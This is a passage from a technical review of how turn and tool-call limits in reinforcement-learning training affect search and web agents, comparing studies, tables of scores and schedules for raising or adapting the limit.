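A limit favours short attempts only to the extent that they earn more reward than unfinished ones. For example, Jayadas and colleagues trained very small agents with a limit of ten turns, which rarely mattered, but many early attempts hit the token limit. With token F1 as the reward, the share of attempts that hit the token limit fell to about 1%. With exact match, it was still between 10% and 36% at the end of training. In the longest runs, the exact-match agent made 6.2 tool calls per attempt at the end, nearly twice as many as the F1 agent.

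Jayadas and colleagues suggest that this is because a finished but wrong answer gets no reward under exact match, just like an unfinished attempt. Under F1, a wrong answer often gets partial credit, so the agent benefits from finishing even when it is not quite right. If they are right, the push towards short attempts should also be stronger on easy questions, where short attempts often succeed, than on hard ones, where they rarely do.

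In seven of the nine runs, accuracy tended to be higher at the points in training when the agent made more tool calls, so shorter attempts don't seem to explain why the F1 agents were more accurate. The main benefit of shorter attempts was that they used less compute.

### Early stopping under generous limits

Search agents can also stop early when their limit is generous. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tested AutoRefine, another way of training search agents, with up to 32 turns. The agent averaged fewer than one search per question on every test set. The paper attributes this to the kind of training collapse that Deng and colleagues described, in which GRPO makes even correct attempts less likely. Someone who saw only the number of searches could mistake this for the effect of a short limit.

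Agents may also be poor at judging when they have enough evidence. *DoGBench* (2026) reports that, in the SeekBench evaluation, search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5% of attempts. Some of these answers may have come from memory, in which case more searching might not have helped.

*KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that sometimes commits to an answer on partial evidence. The agent answered after 57 steps in one attempt and after only 7 in another. In a different case, it kept looking for a source that stated the total it needed and gave up after 13 queries without answering, although it could have calculated the total from what it had found.

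### Comparing search agents trained with different limits

Gao and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter version of ASearcher with a limit of 32 turns. The number of searches rose to about six during training, twice what Search-R1's limit allows. They tested both agents on the same copy of Wikipedia, with another language model judging the answers:

| Average score | Search-R1 | ASearcher |
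|---|---|---|
| Four multi-hop sets | 51.1% | 59.5% |
| Three single-hop sets | 61.2% | 63.2% |

This is consistent with a short limit doing little harm on easy questions and more on hard ones. On the single-hop sets, ASearcher's token F1 was slightly lower, at 60.5% against 61.3%. But the multi-hop gain was uneven. The judged score rose from 58.1% to 77.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only from 58.4% to 60.0% on Bamboogle.

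The two agents also differ in more than the limit. ASearcher used different training questions and a reward based on F1, and its training skipped questions on which all attempts earned the same reward. Training questions alone can make a considerable difference. In *Beyond Turn Limits* (2025), an agent trained on HotpotQA scored 15.6% on BrowseComp, and one trained on harder questions built for the project scored 21.2%.

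The largest ASearcher agent also improved when it was trained on harder questions under the same limit. Gao and colleagues first trained it on questions of mixed difficulty, then only on those that needed at least five tool calls, with a limit of 128 turns throughout. Its score on xBench-DeepSearch rose from 42.1% to 51.1% in the second stage, although some of this gain may simply come from further training.

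Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZipRL*, compared limits of 5, 20 and 30 turns for a training method that teaches agents to compress what they find after every turn. The 20-turn limit gave the best average score over five question sets. This supports the idea that a limit can be too short, but it doesn't show whether the agent trained with five turns stopped too early or learned less for some other reason.

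Their main agent, which has eight billion parameters, was trained with a limit of 20 turns but could use many more in testing. On MuSiQue, its performance levelled off only after about 128 turns. Hu and colleagues attribute the levelling off mainly to the search tool running out of new material. At turn 10, 81% of the retrieved documents named something that had not appeared before, but by turn 128 only 29% did. The agent could therefore search usefully well past its training limit. On four question sets, however, it averaged only about seven turns, so the limit of 20 probably cut off few attempts in training and put little pressure on it to stop early.

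Search-R1 did almost the opposite of what the argument implies. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the seven-billion-parameter model averaged 8.1 searches per question and finished only 20% of its attempts, while ASearcher averaged 3.0 and finished 98%. If they used the published Search-R1 model, an agent trained with room for only three searches kept searching when allowed more, and often failed to answer. This may be partly because the test used a separate tool for finishing, which Search-R1 doesn't have.

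A higher limit can also make training worse. On Wikipedia questions, Zhao and colleagues found that three of their four methods scored about five points higher with a limit of 4 tool-call turns in both training and testing than with a limit of 32.

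## Long limits: deeper search, unused room and unstable training

A high tool-call limit lets an agent search for longer, with mixed results. In experiments with high limits, some agents searched more and did better, some searched more and did worse, and some left most of the extra calls unused.

### Agents that learn to search more

Training often lengthens attempts when the starting model searches little. *MTA-Agent* (2026) trained a model to search with text and images under a limit of six turns. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 2.27 turns and stopped after one or two turns in 62% of attempts. Afterwards, 32% of attempts reached the six-turn limit, so the agent might have used more turns if allowed.

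Attempts also grew steadily longer during training in *Beyond Turn Limits*, while the average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.60. The finished agent's score on BrowseComp rose with the number of tool calls allowed in testing, reaching 33.5% at 100 calls. Neither result comes from comparing training limits, so they show that agents can use many tool calls but not that a higher training limit made them better.

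Reinforcement learning can also reduce the number of searches made by an agent that searches a great deal. *WebSeer* (2025) first trained its agent by imitation, which raised the usual number of tool calls on HotpotQA from about three to ten, with some attempts using as many as 50. After reinforcement learning, most attempts used between five and eight calls. The agent rarely made fewer than five, although the reward didn't penalise short attempts.

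How much of its tool-call budget an agent uses depends partly on what it learned beforehand. *InfoAgent* (2025) compared models trained to imitate attempts with at least ten tool calls and models trained to imitate shorter ones. The models that imitated longer attempts were more accurate on every hard question set but often ran out of context, while the others searched too little on complex questions.

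### Training with 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns

Zhao and colleagues carried out the most direct test of long limits for search agents. They trained Qwen3-8B with the outcome-only Search-R1 method and the three step-level methods, GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO. For each method they trained separate agents with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tool-call turns, then tested every agent under all four limits. The table gives the average exact-match score on the five Wikipedia question sets when the limit was the same in training and testing, with the average number of searches in brackets:

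| Limit | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.5% (1.72) | 47.2% (1.62) | 49.1% (3.00) | 44.6% (2.07) |
| 8 | 44.3% (4.00) | 43.4% (1.42) | 45.2% (2.70) | 44.7% (2.01) |
| 16 | 37.9% (2.51) | 45.0% (1.55) | 42.2% (2.96) | 42.7% (1.69) |
| 32 | 43.3% (5.40) | 42.3% (1.41) | 44.9% (2.16) | 44.3% (2.54) |

Raising the limit from 4 to 32 lowered the score by 6.2 points for Search-R1, 4.9 for GiGPO and 4.2 for IGPO, and made almost no difference for Tree-GRPO. Much of the decline had already happened at a limit of 8, and Search-R1 scored lowest at 16.

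Only Search-R1 searched much more when it was allowed more turns. In their discussion, Zhao and colleagues put the averages under the 32-turn limit at about eight searches for Search-R1 and IGPO and four for the other two methods, but the figures in their detailed results, shown in the table, are much lower. By those figures, GiGPO and IGPO searched less after training with a 32-turn limit than with a 4-turn limit, so excessive searching by the trained agents can't explain their lower scores.

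Scores on MuSiQue also fell with the higher limit, by four or five points for three of the methods and by about 1.5 points for Tree-GRPO. This is unexpected because some MuSiQue questions need four lookups, so a higher limit should help most there.

### Testing with more or fewer turns than in training

Giving agents more turns after training than they had during it made almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues report a gain of at most 0.3 points, although their detailed results show a gain of 0.5 for the Search-R1 agent trained with 8 turns. The Search-R1 agent trained with 4 turns still made fewer than two searches per question when it could use 32. The prompt doesn't mention the limit, so the agent couldn't know it had more turns. The IGPO agent trained with 4 turns averaged 3.00 searches under every test limit, which suggests that it followed a fixed routine.

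Giving an agent fewer turns than in training sometimes did great damage. The next table compares each agent's score under its own training limit with its score under a limit of 4:

| Training limit | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44.3% → 21.0% | 43.4% → 43.4% | 45.2% → 41.4% | 44.7% → 43.3% |
| 16 | 37.9% → 36.0% | 45.0% → 45.0% | 42.2% → 36.8% | 42.7% → 45.8% |
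| 32 | 43.3% → 22.1% | 42.3% → 42.9% | 44.9% → 39.6% | 44.3% → 42.4% |

Zhao and colleagues explain that agents that learn to search more also depend more on having room to do so. This fits GiGPO, whose agents rarely needed more than two searches and lost nothing. It also fits Search-R1, although its agent trained with 8 turns lost more than half its score under a limit of four tool-call turns, which should have allowed the four searches it averaged. The final answer may also use up a turn, since no agent averaged more than 3.00 searches under that limit. An attempt that made a fourth search would then have no turn left to answer.

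The IGPO agent trained with 32 turns averaged only 2.16 searches per question but lost 5.3 points under the lower limit. Nearly all of the loss came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where its score fell from 66.9% to 48.3%. On the other sets it lost less than two points. The agent probably made longer searches on many of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, which the overall average search count does not show.

In the table, the Tree-GRPO agent trained with 16 turns scored 3.1 points higher when tested with 4 turns than with 16, and it searched slightly more under the lower limit. The test limit can't have caused this, because the agent has no information about its limit. This suggests that some differences of about three points in these results have other causes.

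### Why the agents with long limits did worse

Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to unstable training over long attempts. All nine agents trained with Search-R1, GiGPO or IGPO at a higher limit did worse than the same method's four-turn agent, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. But Zhao and colleagues seem to have trained each agent only once, and each method's three longer limits are all compared with the same four-turn agent. If that agent did well by luck, all three limits would look worse than they are.

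The token limit is a more serious problem. Zhao and colleagues list a maximum response length of 4,096 tokens for both training and testing, and they say they changed one factor at a time, so the token limit apparently stayed the same when the turn limit rose from 4 to 32. An attempt that used all 32 turns would have averaged at most 128 tokens per turn. If search results count towards the response and are as long as Search-R1's, which can be up to 500 tokens each, eight searches could nearly reach the limit.

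Raising the turn limit would then have allowed few searches beyond about eight, because long attempts would have run out of tokens before giving an answer. The test results are consistent with this. For the Search-R1 agent trained with 32 turns, raising the test limit from 8 to 16 increased the average number of searches from 4.72 to 5.40, but raising it again to 32 added none. The average may also have stopped rising because the agent finished on its own. Either way, the experiment gave the agent more turns without more tokens, and giving it both may have a different effect.

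The training settings may also have favoured the short limit. The default limit was four turns, and Zhao and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each method to prevent collapse. If they did this under the default limit, the same rates may have been too high for longer attempts.

Another possible cause is that their version of GRPO gives long attempts more weight. Suppose that seven of eight attempts make two searches each and the eighth makes as many as it can. If every search turn has the same length, the eighth attempt supplies 3 of 17 turns, or 18%, under a limit of three searches, and 8 of 22, or 36%, under a limit of eight. A single long attempt can then have a large effect on the update, and if its answer happens to be right, training reinforces all eight searches. This could harm training early on even if the finished agent searches very little, as GiGPO's does. Zhao and colleagues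 didn't test this explanation.

### Where raising the limit stops helping

In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang and colleagues trained separate agents with fixed limits from 10 to 80 steps to look for the saturation point, beyond which a higher limit no longer helps. They used GRPO and the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The tasks come from two benchmarks. In AppWorld, the agent carries out requests by calling functions in nine simulated apps, including shopping, payment and email services. BFCL tests whether it can make the right sequence of function calls. Neither benchmark involves answering questions by searching.

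On AppWorld, the score for the best of eight attempts at each task rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 to about 60% with a limit of 30, then stayed about the same up to 60. On BFCL, the same measure was roughly flat between limits of 20 and 50. Limits above these ranges brought no consistent gain, while the cost of training continued to rise. The upper ends of the ranges are uncertain because the paper also describes both benchmarks as stopping every attempt at 50 steps. If that cap applied here, limits of 60 and 80 allowed no more steps than a limit of 50.

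The lengths of successful attempts help explain where the plateaus begin. Halfway through training, they were as follows:

| | Shortest | Median | 90% took at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 9 steps | 14 steps | 37 steps |
| BFCL | 1 step | 11 steps | 24 steps |

A limit of 10 therefore rules out nearly all the successes that the AppWorld agent could learn from, while a limit of 30 allows most of them. The controller in *Elastic Horizon* uses the same kind of measurement to adjust the limit during training.

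A plateau doesn't mean that every limit within it is equally safe. Zhang and colleagues also compared limits of 15 and 50 by average success over eight attempts. They repeated the seven-billion-parameter runs three times, and the table includes the standard deviation between those runs:

| Model and task | Limit of 15 | Limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, AppWorld | 21.5% ± 2.1 | 31.1% ± 3.1 |
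| 14 billion, AppWorld | 56.6% | 65.8% |
| 7 billion, BFCL | 66.9% ± 1.8 | 60.4% ± 4.5 |
| 14 billion, BFCL | 68.8% | 64.1% |

The longer limit raised scores on AppWorld and lowered them on BFCL for both model sizes. On BFCL, Zhang and colleagues describe the seven-billion-parameter training as unstable, and the spread between runs more than doubled. With only three runs per limit, the gain on AppWorld is clear, but the loss on BFCL is less certain. The loss also fits poorly with the plateau, since a limit of 50 lies inside the range where scores were supposed to be flat and 15 lies below it.

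The saturation point can also refer to the limit in testing, where it depends heavily on how the agent searches. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the Search-R1 agent trained with 4 turns gained nothing from a higher test limit. The agent trained with 32 turns improved from 39.1% with 8 turns to 42.8% with 16, then levelled off at 43.3%. It had a higher saturation point on the same questions but was the worse agent. A high saturation point can therefore mean that an agent needs more searches to answer the same questions.

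ZipRL also did better when trained with a limit of 20 turns than with a limit of 30. Hu and colleagues present this result only as a graph and didn't look into why 30 was worse. The main agent, trained with the limit of 20, averaged only 13.8 turns even on BrowseComp-Plus, so few attempts would have needed between 20 and 30. The difference may come from a small number of long attempts, or from chance.

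In testing, the same agent's gains levelled off much later, when its searches were returning little new information. By turn 256, only 17% of the retrieved documents mentioned anything that had not appeared before. When Hu and colleagues gave the model all the supporting documents for the MuSiQue questions, it answered 51.3% correctly, compared with 36.8% when it had to search for them. A better search tool might close some of that gap, but more turns with the same tool probably would not.

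### What agents do with spare room

*KARL* shows that an agent can make most of its searches after it has found the evidence it needs. Databricks trained the agent from the open model GLM 4.5 Air and allowed up to 200 steps per attempt. The researchers selected 87 BrowseComp-Plus questions for which the untrained model and two successive trained versions had all retrieved every document marked as necessary. All three made most of their searches after retrieving the last of these documents. In attempts that ended with a wrong answer, the untrained model made an average of 134 further searches, the first trained version 96 and the second 57. The share of right answers rose from 53% to 64% and then 71%.

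Some of these further searches were useful, because the agent used them to check whether a candidate answer met every condition in the question. In one attempt, it found the answer at step 7 and then made more than ten further searches. The agent may also have lacked some of the evidence, because the search tool held only the first 512 tokens of each document, which contain 86.5% of the marked evidence. But the researchers found that the trained agent was more accurate than the untrained one even when both had retrieved all the evidence. Some of the apparent need for more searching is therefore difficulty in recognising or using evidence the agent already has.

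Training shortened attempts even on held-out questions that the untrained model always answered correctly, from an average of 51.1 steps to 36.3. The trained agent also searched more widely, retrieving 37% more distinct documents over the same number of searches on BrowseComp-Plus.

Stopping sooner did not always help. The question that the trained agent answered after 57 steps in one attempt and 7 in another had five conditions, and the agent could not confirm the last one. The untrained model kept trying to confirm all five and used up its 200 steps without answering, so committing early at least produced an answer. But the trained agent also gave up early more often than the untrained model. The researchers suspect it had learned a false association between short attempts and right answers.

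In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, attempts with fewer rounds of tool calls generally succeeded more often, except that accuracy dropped from 81.3% to 66.7% when the agent made no calls at all. Comparing attempts at the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but luck can still link fewer calls to success.

Suppose that 60% of attempts at a question find the evidence within three searches, and that 90% of those end with a right answer. The rest have found nothing so far. Half of them guess, with a 5% chance of being right, and half continue, with a 40% chance. The average reward is

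0.6 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.63.

An agent that recognises that it has found nothing will learn to continue rather than guess, even though training appears to discourage long searches. Before division by the standard deviation, the mean advantage is −0.23 for attempts that continue and −0.58 for those that guess. The agent learns to stop too early only if it confuses having found nothing with already having the evidence. An agent that judges its evidence badly could plausibly make this mistake, even if its limit is so high that the limit hardly ever matters.

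*QuarkMedSearch* reports how often a 30-billion-parameter medical search agent finished within its limits of 128 tool calls and 128,000 tokens, before and after reinforcement learning. The agent had already been trained by imitation to search.

| | BrowseComp, before | BrowseComp, after | BrowseComp-ZH, before | BrowseComp-ZH, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts finished | 58.0% | 63.5% | 67.6% | 72.5% |
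| Tool calls when right | 40.0 | 37.1 | 28.1 | 24.0 |

Reinforcement learning made the agent quicker to reach right answers, but over a third of attempts on the English set still hit the limit before finishing. The share of finished attempts rose by about five points on each set, while the scores rose by only about two, so many of the extra finished attempts probably ended in wrong answers.

The agent usually seems to have run out of tokens before calls. The two limits allow only 1,000 tokens per call, and successful attempts used far fewer than 128 calls. The researchers then let the agent delete its search history near the context limit and start again, giving it room to use its remaining calls. Its score rose from 47.0% to 57.6% on BrowseComp and from 57.6% to 67.1% on the Chinese version.

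*KARL* similarly found that the version of its agent trained for BrowseComp-Plus improved as the test limit rose from 10 steps to 200, then levelled off between 200 and 400. The agent could search for this long because it summarised its history whenever the context became too long. Without these summaries, its score fell from 57.0% to 38.9%.

Agents may also use spare tool calls when searching cannot succeed. When Hu and colleagues replaced all the search results with misleading documents, ZipRL's average number of turns on MuSiQue rose from 15.4 to 36.7, while its score fell from 33.0% to 0.2%. A higher limit would only have allowed more wasted searches.

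### Difficulty, ability and noise

Short limits can make agents stop too early, yet the search agents that Zhao and colleagues trained did best with the shortest limit. These findings can be reconciled by comparing each limit with how much searching the questions require. A limit of 10 steps excludes almost every successful attempt on AppWorld, whereas a limit of 4 excludes few on the Wikipedia sets, where Zhao and colleagues think eight searches are enough for nearly all questions. A higher limit on the Wikipedia sets adds few new ways to succeed but many ways to fail. Zhao and colleagues therefore call for harder training questions to test the effects of longer limits.

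A longer attempt helps only if the model is able to make sense of what it finds. *WebSeer* used imitation to teach models of three sizes to use tools more. Accuracy on both question sets tested rose for the 14-billion-parameter model and fell for the seven-billion-parameter model. The three-billion-parameter model lost 3.5 points on HotpotQA but gained 8.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Size doesn't remove the problem, because the 14-billion-parameter model in *Elastic Horizon* still did worse on BFCL with a limit of 50 than with 15.

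Long attempts also make the training signal noisier, because rewarding a right answer can reinforce more unnecessary steps, as it did for Shen and colleagues' web agent under a limit of 30. The problem should be worst early in training, when the agent takes the most unnecessary steps and succeeds least often. Later, a more capable agent may waste fewer steps and benefit more from a long limit. A single fixed limit can therefore be too long early in training and too short by the end.

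## Raising and lowering the limit during training

Most methods that change the limit during training start with a limit that a weak model can use well, then raise it. *Elastic Horizon* can also lower the limit, depending on how long recent successes took, and AnySearch uses a falling budget. Only two of the projects below trained search agents this way. The other evidence comes from web navigation, function calling, games and simulated experiments.

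### Reasons for starting short

Shorter attempts take less time to generate. In *Long-MDR*, generating the attempts for one training step took an average of 14.8 minutes when the limit was 25 turns, and 25.3 minutes in the later steps, when the limit was 50 and then 75. The total time saved was modest because only five of the 25 training steps used the lowest limit. If those five had also taken 25.3 minutes each, generation would have taken about 9% longer overall.

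A short limit should also leave fewer unnecessary turns for the outcome reward to reinforce. If a task needs six turns, a successful attempt can include up to 24 unnecessary turns under a limit of 30, but at most four under a limit of 10. Failed attempts also become shorter, because a weak agent that has lost track of the question cannot continue for many more turns.

Another reason is that exploring may not help much until the agent has basic skills. Shen and colleagues expect a web agent to learn simple skills under a short limit and combine them when the limit rises. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents allowed many turns from the start often reasoned redundantly and took unproductive actions, and that training then collapsed. The paper proposes ScalingInter-RL, which raises the limit in phases.

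The main objection to starting with a low limit is that the agent could learn to stop early and then rarely try the longer searches a higher limit allows. The limit should therefore be raised while it is still cutting off some attempts, since these can use the extra calls immediately.

### How fast the limit rises

ScalingInter-RL increases the limit h by a step δ after every Δ training steps:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + δ,

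where t is the phase. Starting at 5 with δ = 5, for example, the limits would be 5, 10, 15 and 20. Xi and colleagues chose when to change phase from the planned length of training, without extensive tuning.

Shen and colleagues use the rule

hᵢ = clip(h_min · i, h_max),

where i is the training iteration and clip stops the limit from exceeding h_max. They call this schedule multiplicative, but it simply adds h_min at each iteration until it reaches the maximum. Their "additive" alternative adds only one step per iteration.

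| Schedule | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScalingInter-RL, example above | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Shen and colleagues, multiplicative | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Shen and colleagues, additive | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Long-MDR | 25 | 50 | 75 | 75 |

The stages in *Long-MDR* are training steps 1–5, 6–15, 16–20 and 21–25. The last two have the same limit but different training settings.

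Shen and colleagues tested their two schedules on 62 WebArena tasks. After ten iterations, the agent trained with the multiplicative schedule succeeded on 32.3% of them and the one trained with the additive schedule on 29.5%, a difference of fewer than two tasks. They suggest that training on longer attempts early kept the agent from settling on shortcuts. But the additive schedule had only reached a limit of 19 by the tenth iteration, while the multiplicative one had spent eight iterations at 30, so the gain from raising the limit quickly can't be separated from the gain from a higher limit. A fixed limit of 20 did about as well as the additive schedule.

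### Results for search agents

Xi and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO in five environments. In the one based on Search-R1, they compared a 5-turn limit, a 10-turn limit and a limit that grew during training. With 10 turns, the reward rose quickly at first and then collapsed. With 5 turns, it was more stable but levelled off. The growing limit gave the highest final reward. The collapse is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that search agents scored lower when trained with more than four tool-call turns.

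The test scores also favour the growing limit:

| Environment | Untrained | Trained, fixed limit | Trained, growing limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions | 18.8% | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| WebArena (websites) | 9.8% | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 42.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid world) | 66.7% | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| SciWorld (simulated experiments) | 1.5% | 50.5% | 57.0% |

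Most of these gaps are small in absolute terms. The gain on WebArena is two tasks out of 50. On the search test, the growing limit led to 17 more right answers out of 400, a difference that could be due to chance.

The scores imply that the test contained 100 MuSiQue questions and 50 from each of the other six sets. If so, 14 of those 17 answers came from the three mostly single-hop sets, where right answers rose from 70 to 84 out of 150. On the four multi-hop sets, they rose only from 66 to 69 out of 250, and the agent did slightly worse on MuSiQue and Bamboogle. This is surprising, because the multi-hop sets should have gained most if the growing limit had taught the agent to search more deeply. More stable training seems a likelier explanation, if the gain is real. Xi and colleagues also list a maximum of four turns for the search environment, which doesn't match the 5 and 10 in their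 comparison, so it is unclear which limits produced these scores.

*Long-MDR* used much longer attempts. Its nine-billion-parameter agent averaged 14.3 tool calls per attempt in the first five training steps and 21.7 in the last five, while its score on BrowseComp-V³ rose. Even the final average was below the initial limit of 25, so the higher limits directly affected only the longer attempts. Some of these used the extra calls: the attempt that found its answer after 75 calls came from step 16, the first step with a limit of 75. At every training step, wrong attempts averaged more calls than right ones.

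To show why the limit should start low, the researchers also trained an agent with a limit of 75 turns from the beginning. At first, its scores were close to those of an agent limited to 25 turns, but they fell as training continued.

Continued distillation could also explain the fall. Both of these runs used distillation, in which a larger model scores the tokens in the agent's imperfect attempts and training shifts the agent towards the larger model's preferences. The agent with 25 turns also got worse when distillation continued for ten steps, so the same explanation could apply at both limits. The main run, with the growing limit, stopped distillation after five steps.

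The main run also differed in that, around step 20, the agent's choices became much less varied and its reward stopped improving. The researchers went back to a saved version of the model, lowered the learning rate and added a stronger bonus for varied choices, and scores rose again. The final agent came first on five of six benchmarks among the agents of similar size that the researchers list. That result reflects the restart and new settings as well as the growing limit and the brief distillation, so it doesn't show how much the growing limit contributed.

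### Unlearning the habit of stopping

The best evidence on whether agents recover from a short first phase comes from web navigation. In their larger WebVoyager run, Shen and colleagues set the limit to 10 for the first iteration, 20 for the next two and 30 for the remaining nine. On the held-out tasks, attempts first became shorter, as they did throughout training under the fixed limit of 10. Once the limit reached 30, attempts grew longer again, and the agent went back or started a new web search more often.

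One task asked for the baking temperature in an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and more than 50 reviews. Early in training, the agent kept returning to the first recipe it had found. After training with the longer limit, it tried another recipe, saw that this one gave no temperature, and went back to the list to find one that met all the conditions.

The agent trained with the growing limit had final scores of 64.8% on WebVoyager and 26.1% on WebArena, 5.7 and 2.3 percentage points higher than with the fixed limit of 10. The effect varied by site. On the BBC's site and the map site, where training with the limit of 10 had made the agent worse than the untrained model, the growing limit raised success to 81.2% and 66.7%. But success was only 48.3% on Amazon and 45.2% on GitHub, compared with 74.1% and 70.9% for the fixed limit of 10. Shen and colleagues found that the agent sometimes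 left a site to search the web when the site's own filters would have worked better.

The agent therefore did not keep a habit of making short attempts, but it had little time to form one because only three of the 12 iterations had a limit below 30. The training method also never penalises unfinished attempts. GRPO can penalise them, so starting with a low limit could do more lasting harm under GRPO.

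The search agents provide weaker evidence on this point. The *Long-MDR* agent made more tool calls as its limit rose, but it was already making long searches when reinforcement learning began, because it had been trained to imitate demonstrations with an average of about 25 useful rounds of tool calls. Its first limit was also higher than the whole budget in many other projects. The reward subtracted 0.1 from unsuccessful attempts with fewer than three tool calls, but this penalty had limited effect because rewards could not fall below zero and a completely wrong answer already scored zero.

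### Setting the limit from recent successes

The schedules above raise the limit at fixed times, whether or not the agent is ready. Zhang and colleagues instead adjust it after every training step, using the lengths of successful attempts:

1. Record the length of each successful attempt and keep the 100 most recent lengths.
2. Once there are at least 20, find the 90th percentile B, the length within which 90% of these attempts succeeded.
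3. Add some headroom Δ, normally 10 steps, to get a target. The target must stay between 5 and 50.
4. Move the limit part of the way towards the target.

The update is

K_new = (1 − α) · K + α · (B + Δ),

where K is the current limit and α, normally 0.1, sets how quickly it moves. Zhang and colleagues chose the 90th percentile because the average length would leave too little room for harder tasks, while the maximum could depend on one unusually inefficient attempt.

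Suppose the limit is 15 and the 90th percentile is 12. The target is 12 + 10 = 22, so the new limit is

0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 22 = 15.7.

If the 90th percentile stayed at 12, the limit would reach about 19.6 after ten updates and then approach 22. The same rule lowers a limit that is too high. With the same target, the first update would lower a limit of 50 to 47.2.

Rounding can stop the limit from rising. The detailed algorithm rounds each result down to a whole number, so 15.7 becomes 15 and the next update starts from 15 again. With α = 0.1, the limit would rise only if the target were at least ten steps above it. With a headroom of 10, the 90th percentile would have to equal the limit, which means at least a tenth of recent successes would have to use every step. Zhang and colleagues report final limits such as 28.1, which suggests that their experiments did not round the limit to a whole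 number.

### Escaping a limit that is too low

The controller estimates how many steps the agent needs from the lengths of its successful runs. These can't exceed the limit in force at the time, so the estimate can be too low. If the limit is 15, every recorded success takes at most 15 steps, even if the agent could solve many more tasks in 25.

The headroom is meant to solve this problem. Without rounding, the limit keeps rising as long as the 90th percentile is less than ten steps below it. If an agent's successes use nearly all the steps allowed, the limit therefore rises, and the agent may then produce longer successes that raise it further. In one experiment on AppWorld, Zhang and colleagues started with a limit of 10, which was far too low, and the controller raised it. When the limit started at 50, the controller lowered it.

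This works only if the agent solves some tasks in an intermediate number of steps. Suppose it can solve some tasks in at most 12 steps and all the others need at least 30. A limit that started at 15 would rise towards 22 and stop there. The agent would never complete any of the longer tasks, so the controller would get no signal that a higher limit could help.

The controller also can't adjust the limit without successes. Halfway through training on AppWorld, the shortest successful attempt took nine steps. If no task could be solved in fewer, an initial limit of eight would produce no successes and never change. Even a suitable limit may remain unchanged for a while, because the untrained seven-billion-parameter model succeeded on only about 2% of tasks. At that rate, it would need nearly 1,000 attempts to collect 20 successes.

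Mixing easy and hard tasks causes a related problem. If 95% of successes come from easy tasks that take at most five steps, the 90th percentile is at most five, however long the other successes are. The limit then depends on what the agent needs for tasks it already solves often. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single limit for all tasks may be too low for hard ones, and suggest setting limits by difficulty.

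The AppWorld results suggest that the current limit does influence the measurement. Halfway through training, 90% of the successes that Zhang and colleagues analysed took 37 steps or fewer, which would give a target of about 47. The longest took 50 steps, so these attempts probably came from a run with a generous limit. Under the controller, the limit ended at 28.1. If it had settled by then, the 90th percentile was only about 18. The agent may have learned to finish sooner, or the lower limit may have stopped attempts that would have succeeded with more steps. The lower limit probably did little harm on AppWorld, where fixed limits above 30 brought no consistent gain.

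Zhang and colleagues also varied the headroom on AppWorld:

| Headroom | Final limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 15.4% |
| 5 | 22.9 | 12.1% |
| 10 | 28.1 | 39.5% |
| 15 | 28.7 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 35.9 | 33.1% |

With no headroom, the limit could only shrink or stay the same, and it fell to 6.8, so some headroom is necessary. The other results are hard to interpret because runs with similar final limits had different success rates. Headrooms of 10 and 15 ended at almost the same limit, but their success rates differed by 13.6 percentage points. With α = 0.2 and α = 1, the final limits were again about 28, but the success rates were 30.9% and 24.8%.

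Zhang and colleagues say that differences between neighbouring headrooms are comparable to the variation between repeated runs, but the standard deviation they report for the normal settings is only 2.4 points. Either how the limit reaches its final value matters a great deal, or training varies more between runs than three repetitions showed. The limit may also not have settled, since its standard deviation was 12.8 steps over the last 50 training steps with the normal settings.

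### The controller against fixed limits and schedules

Zhang and colleagues compared the controller with two fixed limits and their own versions of the two schedules. These are the average success rates over eight attempts at each task:

| Training limit | AppWorld, 7 billion | AppWorld, 14 billion | BFCL, 7 billion | BFCL, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
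| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Stages, after Shen and colleagues | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Gradual rise, after ScalingInter-RL | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

The controller scored highest in all four columns. Its largest lead over the next best method was 10.3 points, for the larger model on AppWorld, but Zhang and colleagues trained the larger model only once with each method. With the smaller model, which they trained three times, the leads were 2.2 and 2.5 points, about the same as the standard deviation between runs.

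Both schedules differ from the originals. The gradual schedule raises the limit by 0.2 at every training step, from 10 to 50, reaching 50 only at the final step, whereas ScalingInter-RL raises it in phases. The other schedule uses limits of 15, 20, 30 and 50, whereas Shen and colleagues' rule would give 15, 30, 45 and 50. It is also used with GRPO instead of imitation of successful attempts. The smaller model's poor result on BFCL, which was worse than its results with both fixed limits, is therefore not strong evidence against the original method.

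The comparison omits a fixed limit of 30, which is close to where the controller ended on AppWorld. Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller model with that limit in a separate test of fixed limits, and its score for the best of eight attempts reached about 60%, compared with 56.9% for the controller. A well-chosen fixed limit may therefore work just as well on AppWorld. The controller's practical advantage would be finding a reasonable limit without a separate training run for each candidate, although developers still have to choose the headroom, and the results were sensitive to it.

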